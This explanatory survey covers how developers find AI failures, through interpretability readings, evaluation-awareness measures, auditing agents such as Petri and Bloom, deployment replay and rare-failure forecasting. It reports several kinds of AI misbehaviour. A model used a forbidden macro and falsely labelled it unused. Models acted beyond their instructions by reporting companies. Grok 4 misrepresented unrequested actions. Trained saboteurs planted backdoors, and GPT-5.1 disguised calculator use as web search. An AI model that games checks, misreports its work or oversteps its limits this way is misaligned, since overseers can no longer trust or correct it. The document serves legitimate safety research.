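During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task that prohibited macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway, and its script set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Both the macro and the false label were in the transcript. The NLA's descriptions also referred to a grader that the label might mislead, which the model's written reasoning did not mention.

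Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this kind of reading on a different model and a much simpler task. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but almost always gave an even one when it was included. It never mentioned the reward in those cases, although the NLA's descriptions did.

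The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token and used the edit to steer the model, as they had in the rhyming example. This increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random direction did. The edit changed only what the descriptions said about the reward, so it probably didn't work by directly promoting odd numbers. This is good evidence that an NLA can capture an unspoken consideration that affects an answer. It doesn't confirm the explanation of the macro case, which involved another model and a longer task. The researchers also note that Opus's behaviour on the number task was brittle.

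The explanation for the language failure is the most useful of the three to a developer, because it led to specific data that someone could correct. But all three are successes that Anthropic chose to publish. To decide how much effort to put into such investigations, a developer would need to know how often the same tools produced no useful explanation, or a convincing but wrong one.

### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

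A model may do well on a test only because it recognised that it was being tested, and an NLA can help detect this. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was 16% on tests of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never said it suspected a test in those cases. It was under 1% on real claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed training on their data.

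Comparing these figures is informative because the researchers used the same procedure throughout. They counted a transcript as aware if a judge model found awareness in the description of any of the 50 sampled tokens. Two of the researchers labelled 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced a suspicion.

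Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the model's activations directly, using a direction that distinguished activations on a prompt announcing a test from those on a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The measure therefore responds to something related to being tested.

The 26% is not a measure of belief, partly because it depends on the rule that one token in 50 is enough. If each sampled description had an independent chance r of showing awareness, then:

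share of transcripts counted as aware = 1 − (1 − r)⁵⁰

A share of 26% corresponds to an r of only 0.6%. With the same r, sampling 10 tokens would give a share of 6%, and sampling 200 would give 70%. Descriptions from one transcript are not independent, so in practice the share would probably vary less with the number of tokens, but no particular number gives the "true" share.

A model can also recognise a test format without believing that a test is in progress. For SWE-bench Verified, some of the descriptions name the benchmark, which a model might recognise from its training data. A conversation's subject can mislead the judge too. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were about designing evaluations.

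It would take less work to ask the model afterwards whether a transcript came from a test. But the model can reread the whole transcript and notice clues it missed while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. A probe would also take little work to run, but nobody can label its training examples with what the model really believed. A developer could instead label transcripts as tests or real conversations, but the probe might then learn to distinguish their subjects or writing styles.

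## How can failures be found by generating test cases?

Internal tools can examine only conversations that have already taken place. Developers can also create new ones by having a language model write test cases, then running them on the model they are studying. Generated tests can cover situations that no user has created yet, such as the obscure file format in an earlier example, and most can be run without access to activations.

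### The search loop

Most methods repeat a loop in which a generator proposes an input, the model responds, and a program or judge model scores the response. The score guides the choice of the next input. After enough rounds, the developer groups the failures by what went wrong.

Suppose the developer of the example service wants to find mistakes in everyday arithmetic. In the first round, a generator writes ten questions on ten topics, including prices, recipes and train times, and works out the answers with a calculator. The model gets nine right, but for a train that leaves at 23:40 and arrives at 00:25, it gives a journey time of 23 hours 15 minutes instead of 45 minutes.

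In the second round, the generator writes five more questions about times:

| Start | End | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | 06:00 | 8 h | 16 h |
| 23:50 | 01:40 | 1 h 50 min | 22 h 10 min |
| 20:30 | 00:15 | 3 h 45 min | 20 h 15 min |
| 21:10 | 23:40 | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |
| 11:30 | 13:15 | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 45 min |

Every wrong answer comes from subtracting the smaller clock time from the larger one, so the failure mode is ignoring midnight. The two correct answers show that the model can handle times on the same day.

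### Dividing effort between new topics and known weak spots

The developer now has to decide whether to ask more questions about times or try another topic. PROBELLM, the search program that Huang and colleagues built, makes this choice with Monte Carlo tree search. Each test is a point on a tree, and new tests branch off from earlier ones. A "Macro" step writes a question on a topic unlike those already covered, while a "Micro" step changes a detail of an existing question. The program follows the branch with the highest priority:

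priority = failures / tries + β × √(ln(total tries) / tries)

The first term favours branches that have often produced failures, and the second favours branches that have rarely been tried. The constant β sets the balance between them.

In the arithmetic example, with each topic as a branch and β at 0.5, questions about times have 4 failures in 6 tries and a priority of 1.00. Questions about recipes have no failures in one try and a priority of 0.82, so the program asks about times next. If ten more questions about times bring the total to 8 failures in 16 tries, the priority of times falls to 0.72 and that of recipes rises to 0.90, so the program switches to recipes.

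PROBELLM's generator can use web search and Python to establish the right answer. The software groups the failures by comparing both the questions and descriptions of the errors, because comparing questions alone would tend to group them by topic. A language model then describes each group, using typical failures, borderline failures and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly.

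Huang and colleagues ran 500 tests on each of 12 models, starting from questions in five public benchmarks. Tests cost less than 10 cents each on average in every setting, so testing one model cost less than $50. Failure rates ranged from 31% to 90%, depending on the model and benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, the program found 19 groups averaging about 13 failures each, whereas the existing benchmarks produced 4 groups averaging 60. Retraining models on a mix of failed and correctly answered questions improved their results on similar hard questions without lowering their general scores.

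Some of these failures are probably false, because PROBELLM counts a failure when a model gives the right answer but the reference answer is wrong. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. The table shows how much wrong reference answers could matter for four OpenAI models if 6.4% of each model's reference answers were wrong.

| Model | Tests failed | Groups of failures | Largest share of failures that wrong reference answers could explain |
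|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75% | 16 | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 10 | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 5 | 22% |

False failures therefore become a bigger problem as models improve. The failure rate also depends on which model writes the tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of the tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote and 56% of those that Llama 3.3 70B wrote. Huang and colleagues take the higher rate as a sign that the Llama generator exposes more failures, but Llama may also have written more faulty tests.

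Between 32% and 51% of the failures, depending on the model, didn't fit into any group. Some may be isolated mistakes, and others may belong to failure modes with too few examples to form a group. On Llama 3.1 8B, PROBELLM left 37% of failures ungrouped, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR, two earlier methods.

### Auditing agents

PROBELLM needs questions with a correct answer, so it can't test for flattery or unauthorised actions, but auditing agents can. Anthropic released one of these, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short scenario, known as a seed instruction, and an auditor model turns it into a simulated conversation. The auditor plays the user, invents tools for the model under test and makes up their results. It can also go back several turns to try a different approach, or write the opening of the model's reply.

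A judge model then reads the finished transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the judge scores each type of behaviour from 1 to 10 and writes a justification that can cite numbered messages.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some conversations, a model acted as an agent in an invented company, and the auditor hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents for a routine task. Several models tried to report the company, some even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm.

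The researchers then changed one part of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when they had less freedom to act, when the company's leaders weren't involved, or when the wrongdoing was less serious. An ordinary log would rarely contain such matched conversations, so generated tests can help explain a failure as well as discover it. They show which circumstances matter, but not what happens inside the model.

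Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number of seed instructions to 181. Two auditor models ran every scenario and three judges scored each transcript, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each model tested. The researchers noticed that Grok 4 often took actions nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned.

#### Cost and lost evidence

An auditor rereads the whole conversation before each turn, so cost grows faster than the length of the audit. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor reads 210,000 tokens in a 20-turn audit and 820,000 in a 40-turn one. At Claude Fable 5.2's standard input price, that reading costs $1.68 and $6.56 respectively, not counting the auditor's output or the other models. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists the maximum number of turns as one of the two main controls on cost. It recommends letting the judge reason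 for longer, because the judge runs only once per audit.

At these rates, the auditor's reading for 2,100 audits of 20 turns would cost about $3,500. Treutlein and colleagues ran roughly that many audits on each model in their saboteur experiment, using Anthropic's internal version of Petri. Without the researcher's help, the agent's summary and average scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

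The transcripts contained clear sabotage by the other two, and the judge had almost always flagged it. The evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of results. For example, if 20 transcripts score 10 and the other 2,080 average 3, the overall average is only 3.07. The researcher found the saboteurs within two hours by reading high-scoring transcripts. A developer should therefore look at the worst cases before the averages.

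#### Measuring a behaviour someone has found

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures a chosen behaviour. The researcher describes the behaviour, and one model works out what would count as an example. It then invents scenarios, an agent plays them out, and a judge scores the results. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

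Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, including flattery of delusional users and resistance to being shut down. They say the evaluations took only a few days to design and generate. To validate Bloom, they gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways. Bloom distinguished the instructed models from ordinary ones for every behaviour except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour someone has described, but a secret instruction may produce more consistent behaviour than a natural failure would.

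The result also depends on the agent playing the user. When the test was for a habit of growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, the gap between instructed and ordinary models was only about 1 point with GPT-5 as the agent, compared with about 6 points with other agents. A low score may therefore mean that the agent failed to provoke the behaviour.

### Training an investigator

Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train investigator models that provoke a described behaviour. An investigator writes a prompt, the target model answers, and training rewards prompts that produce the behaviour. This works poorly for rare behaviours. If one prompt causes a failure in 1 of 1,000 answers and another in 1 of 100,000, ten answers to each will usually contain no failures, so the investigator can't learn that the first prompt is better.

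In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's solution is to take answers from a separate proposal model and use them to calculate a smoother reward, called the propensity bound. A bound of this kind has a simple form. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the target gives answer y to prompt x, q(y | x) the probability that the proposal model gives it, and J(y) a score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer shows the behaviour. Then:

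average of J over the target's answers = average of J × p / q over the proposal model's answers

log(average of J over the target's answers) ≥ average of (log J + log p − log q) over the proposal model's answers

The first line corrects for sampling answers from a different model, the proposal model. It holds as long as the proposal model can produce every answer that shows the behaviour. The second line follows because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms.

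If the proposal model writes only failing answers, in the same proportions as the target's own failures, the bound is exact. It equals −6.9 for the prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers and −11.5 for the one that fails once in 100,000. Training can therefore favour the first prompt even though the target has not yet failed on either. A poor proposal model makes the bound too low, so the investigator may overlook a good prompt.

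According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce trained these investigators to write realistic prompts for open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Some of the failures the investigators found were responses involving self-harm. Transluce has also begun systematically varying features of the prompts to see which affect the behaviour.

This method needs more access than Petri. To calculate the bound, a developer must know how likely the target is to produce a particular answer, which many commercial services don't reveal. Training also takes many attempts. With 64,000 prompts, ten answers each and 500 tokens per answer, it would process 320 million tokens, or 16% of the example service's daily traffic. That is practical for one serious behaviour, but a list of thousands would take a great deal of computation.

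### A search with known answers

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used planted flaws to test a search on much simpler models. Liu and Yang trained eight models on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to predict either death or a combined outcome of death and dependency. They made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. Some flaws made the model underestimate the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others added a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point.

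GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which had flaws. It could submit data for invented patients and see each model's predictions but not its parameters. In a typical audit, which took 16 minutes, GPT-6 Astra used its calculation tool 12 times.

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). All three misses involved the same model, which had the smallest reversed effect. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the result is based on 24 independent cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

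Access to the models' parameters helped Astra little. Astra also wrote a formula to reproduce each model's predictions. For the two unmodified neural networks, this formula explained 94.7% of the variation in predictions when Astra could only query the models, and 95.1% when it could also read their parameters.

False positives were much more common than misses. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these described something real but too small to pass, such as a slight step in risk. For about 15% of the 1,089, a further check did not find the reported problem in the model.

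Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of its 69 successful audits, which would make checking easy if a developer knew that the model had a flaw. But it also reported problems in 21 of the 24 audits of unmodified models, and the first problem it listed passed the check in only 6 audits.

The flaws were easier to find than most failures in a language model:

- Astra's instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for.
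- Two-thirds of the flaws changed the prediction enough to turn a 50% risk into about 27% or 73%.
- The underestimated groups contained 6–13% of patients. Even with the smallest group, 50 random patients would have a 95% chance of including someone affected. The example service would need 100,000 conversations for the same chance of seeing its failure.
- Each model had only 25 inputs and returned one number, whereas a chatbot accepts and produces almost any text.

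Liu and Yang wrote a program specifically to look for these kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. The comparison favours the program, since they also gave it a list of known risk factors. But the result still suggests that a simple search may work as well as a powerful model when a developer knows what kind of flaw to look for.

### Asking the model itself

Asking a model about its failures takes little effort, but the model may lack information about them or may deny them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained AuditBench's models to deny theirs.

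Indirect questions sometimes work better. After their experiment, Treutlein and colleagues had one saboteur model continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", and it wrote "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." A single continuation could be a fluke, but the researchers knew this one was true.

In work published in December 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

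The share of misbehaviour the model concealed differs from that figure because it depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour, and if it misbehaved in half of them, to about 9%. The rate could also be different in ordinary use, where misbehaviour is less common.

Confessions are useful for discovery because they can reveal failures that nobody thought to ask about. But they can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't detected. If a model calculates that a train takes 23 hours 15 minutes to travel from 23:40 to 00:25 and doesn't detect the error, it will probably report that it answered correctly. Reviewers would also have to check false confessions, as they check a judge's false flags.

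### Narrow starting scenarios

Anthropic acknowledges that 111 seed instructions are too few to explore many unusual cases. More scenarios help, and Anthropic's internal audit used about 700. Software can also write the scenarios. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a version of Bloom that turns a short description of a behaviour into seed instructions and scoring criteria for Petri.

However, the scenarios depend on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues used different models to write political questions, GPT-5's were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant. Using several models reduces the risk that one model's tendencies will determine what the search covers.

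A broad scoring category can also catch failures that nobody described in advance. Probably nobody at OpenAI would have written a scenario to test whether ChatGPT mentioned goblins too often. But Anthropic's internal audit includes a score for unprompted bizarre behaviour, and the researcher found many examples of sabotage by reading transcripts that scored highly on it. This works only if the odd behaviour appears in one of the conversations.

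### Judges that make mistakes

Gupta and colleagues compared judge models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the humans, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and its largest disagreements showed no systematic pattern. GPT-5 was less consistent and often gave different scores when it judged the same transcript again. Forty transcripts covering 12 behaviours are enough for only a rough comparison.

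A search can make judge errors a bigger problem, because it looks for high scores whether or not they are correct. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes Transluce's plan to train a model that turns questions about AI behaviour into programs anyone can run. One example tests whether a model deliberately performs worse when it is being evaluated. The program generates 20 tasks of a chosen type and runs each one with and without a label identifying it as a safety evaluation. A judge scores the answers from 0 to 10, and the program reports a problem if the average is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

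Suppose the label has no effect, but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of:

√(2² / 20 + 2² / 20) = 0.63

A difference above 1.5 would occur by chance in about 0.9% of tests. That is acceptable for one type of task, but a search through 1,000 types would produce about nine false discoveries. Repeating the test on those nine with new tasks would probably eliminate all of them. Being able to repeat a test this way is one advantage of writing a question as a program, although repetition doesn't correct a judge that makes the same mistake each time.

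The auditor can also make mistakes, so Petri's judge scores whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario and whether the conversation got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises checking these scores first and discarding or rerunning failed audits, because the other scores from a failed audit don't measure the model's behaviour.

### Settings the model recognises

To make its tests harder to recognise, Petri 2.0 uses a classifier that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends it back for rewriting if it seems unrealistic. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions, adding background details and making opportunities to misbehave less obvious. These changes reduced stated suspicion of a test by a median of 47% in Claude models. Anthropic expected unstated suspicion to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

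The changes also led several models to take fewer unrequested actions, apparently because they no longer noticed some of the opportunities to misbehave. A lower score could therefore mean that a model behaved well or that it missed the opportunity. To tell which, a developer needs to check whether the model read the relevant document or message.

Anthropic added another approach in Petri 3.0, which it handed over to Meridian Labs to make the tool independent of any AI developer. This approach, an add-on called Dish, tests the model inside the software that customers use. According to Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri*, this software supplies the model's instructions and tools, so the auditor no longer has to invent them.

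Other research from Anthropic gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code. In audits for reward hacking, this raised the average realism win rate, which compares audits with real use, from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic audits, but models may still have recognised many of the improved ones as tests.

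### A search doesn't measure real-world frequency

A search deliberately looks for inputs that cause failures, so its failure rate is a poor measure of how often the model fails in ordinary use. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores are largely arbitrary for this reason. Suppose 20 of 181 scenarios tempt a model to deceive the user, and it does so in half of them, for an overall deception rate of 5.5%. Adding 20 more scenarios of the same kind would raise the rate to 10% without any change in the model.

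Comparing models on the same scenarios avoids part of this problem, but the ranking can still depend on the settings. Gupta and colleagues ranked models by how often they favoured themselves and measured how well the rankings agreed across settings, with 1 meaning that the ranking never changed. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples Bloom received, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning its models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias under nearly all settings, so its first place is more reliable than the order of the other models.

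For the example service, a search might find a prompt that makes the model fail 40% of the time. The developer could then study the failure and test a fix, but wouldn't know whether the failure affects 30 customers a day or none. To find out, the developer would need a sample of conversations that resemble the ones customers really have.

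## What can old conversations, training data and earlier versions reveal about a new model?

A developer who keeps a log already has such a sample. The answers in it come from an older model, but the developer can discard them and have the new model answer the same messages. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on conversations with four reasoning models in the GPT-5 series.

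### Replaying a conversation with a new model

A simulation has five steps:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and removes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated auditor searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers write fixed instructions for a judge model on each kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers it flags is the forecast.
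5. After release, the same judge reads real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the rates.

Suppose a customer of the example service asked for a recipe, then for the quantities for 12 people, then complained that the quantities were wrong. If the software picks the customer's second message, the new model receives the recipe request, the old model's recipe and the question about quantities. It doesn't receive the complaint, which was about the old model's answer.

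Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They tracked 20 categories of failure, from hateful content to lying about tool results. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic and anything with a file attached.

The method is affordable. For the example service, 200,000 conversations contain 400 million tokens, or a fifth of a day's traffic, and take up 1.6 GB. At the batch prices given earlier, judging them separately on each of 20 categories would cost about $1,200 with GPT-5.6 Luna or $45,000 with Claude Fable 5.2.

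### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, which came from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. For failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

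Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so they could not show a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the hard prompts score 7 out of 10, a much less decisive difference.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast of a failure rate was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others and usually stay that way. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a log correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

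The researchers had registered a test of exactly that comparison in advance. It measured how surprising each forecast made the real count:

loss = −(K / N) × log p − (1 − K / N) × log(1 − p)

Here K is the number of failures in N answers and p is the forecast rate. The simulation had a lower loss than the old rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was not significantly lower (p-value 0.66). The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 answers.

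| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Errors on common failures affect the average loss most. The excellent forecast for lying about tools almost exactly offset the poor one for fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining shortfall.

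The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers most need to know about the larger changes, but nobody can tell before release which categories they will affect. A sensible developer would therefore compare the old rate with the forecast and investigate when they differ widely.

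Some of the forecasts were also made after release. The team registered a first set no later than the day after GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the software and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone had looked at the real outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The simulation did not significantly beat the old rates in any of the three versions of the analysis.

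### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, a model uses a web-browsing tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release by having the new model answer old prompts. Their automated audit found the behavior, so OpenAI would have known about it in advance. This is the best evidence that the method can discover failures as well as count them. Reading the old log would not have revealed the problem, because the older model didn't behave this way.

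Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 is only one discovery, and it was an easy one, since it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, according to OpenAI.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was then too low by a factor of 21. At a million answers a day, a developer would have expected 17 cases and got 352. To find out why, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which splits the error in two:

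forecast / real rate = (replay of GPT-5.2's conversations / replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations / real rate)

The ratio between the two replays measures the effect of using old prompts. The ratio between the rate in the replay of GPT-5.4's conversations and the real rate measures how closely the simulated service matched the real one. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the two services. If the simulation had matched perfectly, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the mismatch arose mainly because they ran the simulation on different software from the software that serves users, a problem they have since fixed.

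A developer can partly check for this before a release by replaying the current model's conversations through the current model. If the simulated and real rates differ, the error comes from the simulation. But this check could still miss a behavior that only the new model has, such as a new way of using a tool.

### Prompts that don't look like tests

Real conversations also avoid much of the problem of models recognising tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 finished transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

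The researchers also searched written reasoning for thoughts about oversight, such as what a grader might want. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests. This comparison somewhat favoured the simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model continues conversations that contain another model's answers, and it might detect the difference.

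### Replaying an agent's work

Replaying an agent's conversations is harder because its tools depend on files and services outside the conversation. A coding agent may have made hundreds of tool calls to systems that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the damage that the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution was to have another model simulate the tools' results. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave the simulating model the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the real continuations from the simulated ones. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of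 them; random guessing would give 50%. A stronger judge might still find differences.

Companies that aren't AI developers can do something similar. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated conversations for testing customer-service agents at the digital bank Nubank. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls, including some caused by a server set up without the component that interprets them. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's existing systems and keeping the two consistent.

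### What a log needs for replays

A log can therefore be valuable even if reading it reveals few failures. For chat, this doesn't require keeping every conversation. A random sample of a few hundred thousand is enough for common failures, but it should be recent. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain part of this.

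For agents, the sample should also include the files as they were at the time and the results of tool calls. It should cover business customers as well as consumers.

Small samples limit what a replay can show about rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The example service's failure is six times as common, so a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain about six cases. If the new model failed twice as often, it would produce about 12. The difference of 6 would have a standard error of √(6 + 12) = 4.2, so it could easily be due to chance. With a million conversations, the counts would be about 30 and 60, and the difference would be more than three standard errors.

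### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers without access to a company's private logs can replay public conversations instead. WildChat contains a million chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, which users agreed to share. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them through newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts were right about which of two OpenAI models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

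In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to that in real use. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work as in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

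This kind of test needs only the ability to send prompts and read answers, so it works on models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the auditing agent described earlier, the two rankings almost matched (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

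Public chats can therefore replace private ones for a rough comparison of models on everyday failures, but not yet for agents. Only a company with private data can check how inaccurate the results from public chats are.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

By the sample-size rule given earlier, a replay would need 300 million conversations for a 95% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 100 million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller sample. A prompt that got an acceptable answer may still have a small chance of producing a bad one. The highest of these chances in a sample tend to follow a pattern, which the researchers extend to larger samples.

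If p is the probability that a prompt produces the failure, Jones and colleagues convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For the highest scores, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the logarithm of this share often falls roughly in a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To find the score Q(n) that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve:

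Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

p = exp(−exp(−Q(n)))

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts on the example model. One prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. These points have scores of −2.22 and −1.93, and the line through them has a = −8.00 and b = −22.38. For a million prompts:

Q = −(13.82 − 22.38) / (−8.00) = −1.07

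p = exp(−exp(1.07)) = 5.4%

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces the failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

If the developer had collected one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts, it would almost certainly have seen no failures. But according to the forecast, a million prompts will probably include one that fails about once in 18 attempts.

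Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Both sets of prompts came from the same source, which makes forecasting easier.

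#### Later tests

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found the method much less reliable on real prompts. They used WildChat messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was about 60 times too low.

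They show that this happens whenever the sample lacks a rare kind of input that appears in use. In the earlier example of a model that corrupts files in an obscure format, prompts about other formats would give a smooth line, but it would not help predict failures on the obscure one. Since no formula can make up for the missing prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases follow the line. This training cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

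*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different obstacle, the amount of computation needed to measure p. A developer can calculate p in a single pass from the model's token probabilities if the failure is one exact sentence, but has to sample answers and judge them if many different answers would count as failures. Seeing a 1 in 10,000 failure once takes about 30,000 answers, so measuring 1,000 prompts would take 30 million, a month's traffic at the example service.

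Angell and colleagues use steering to make a copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They sample from the copy and correct for the difference between the two models with the formula given earlier for proposal models. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

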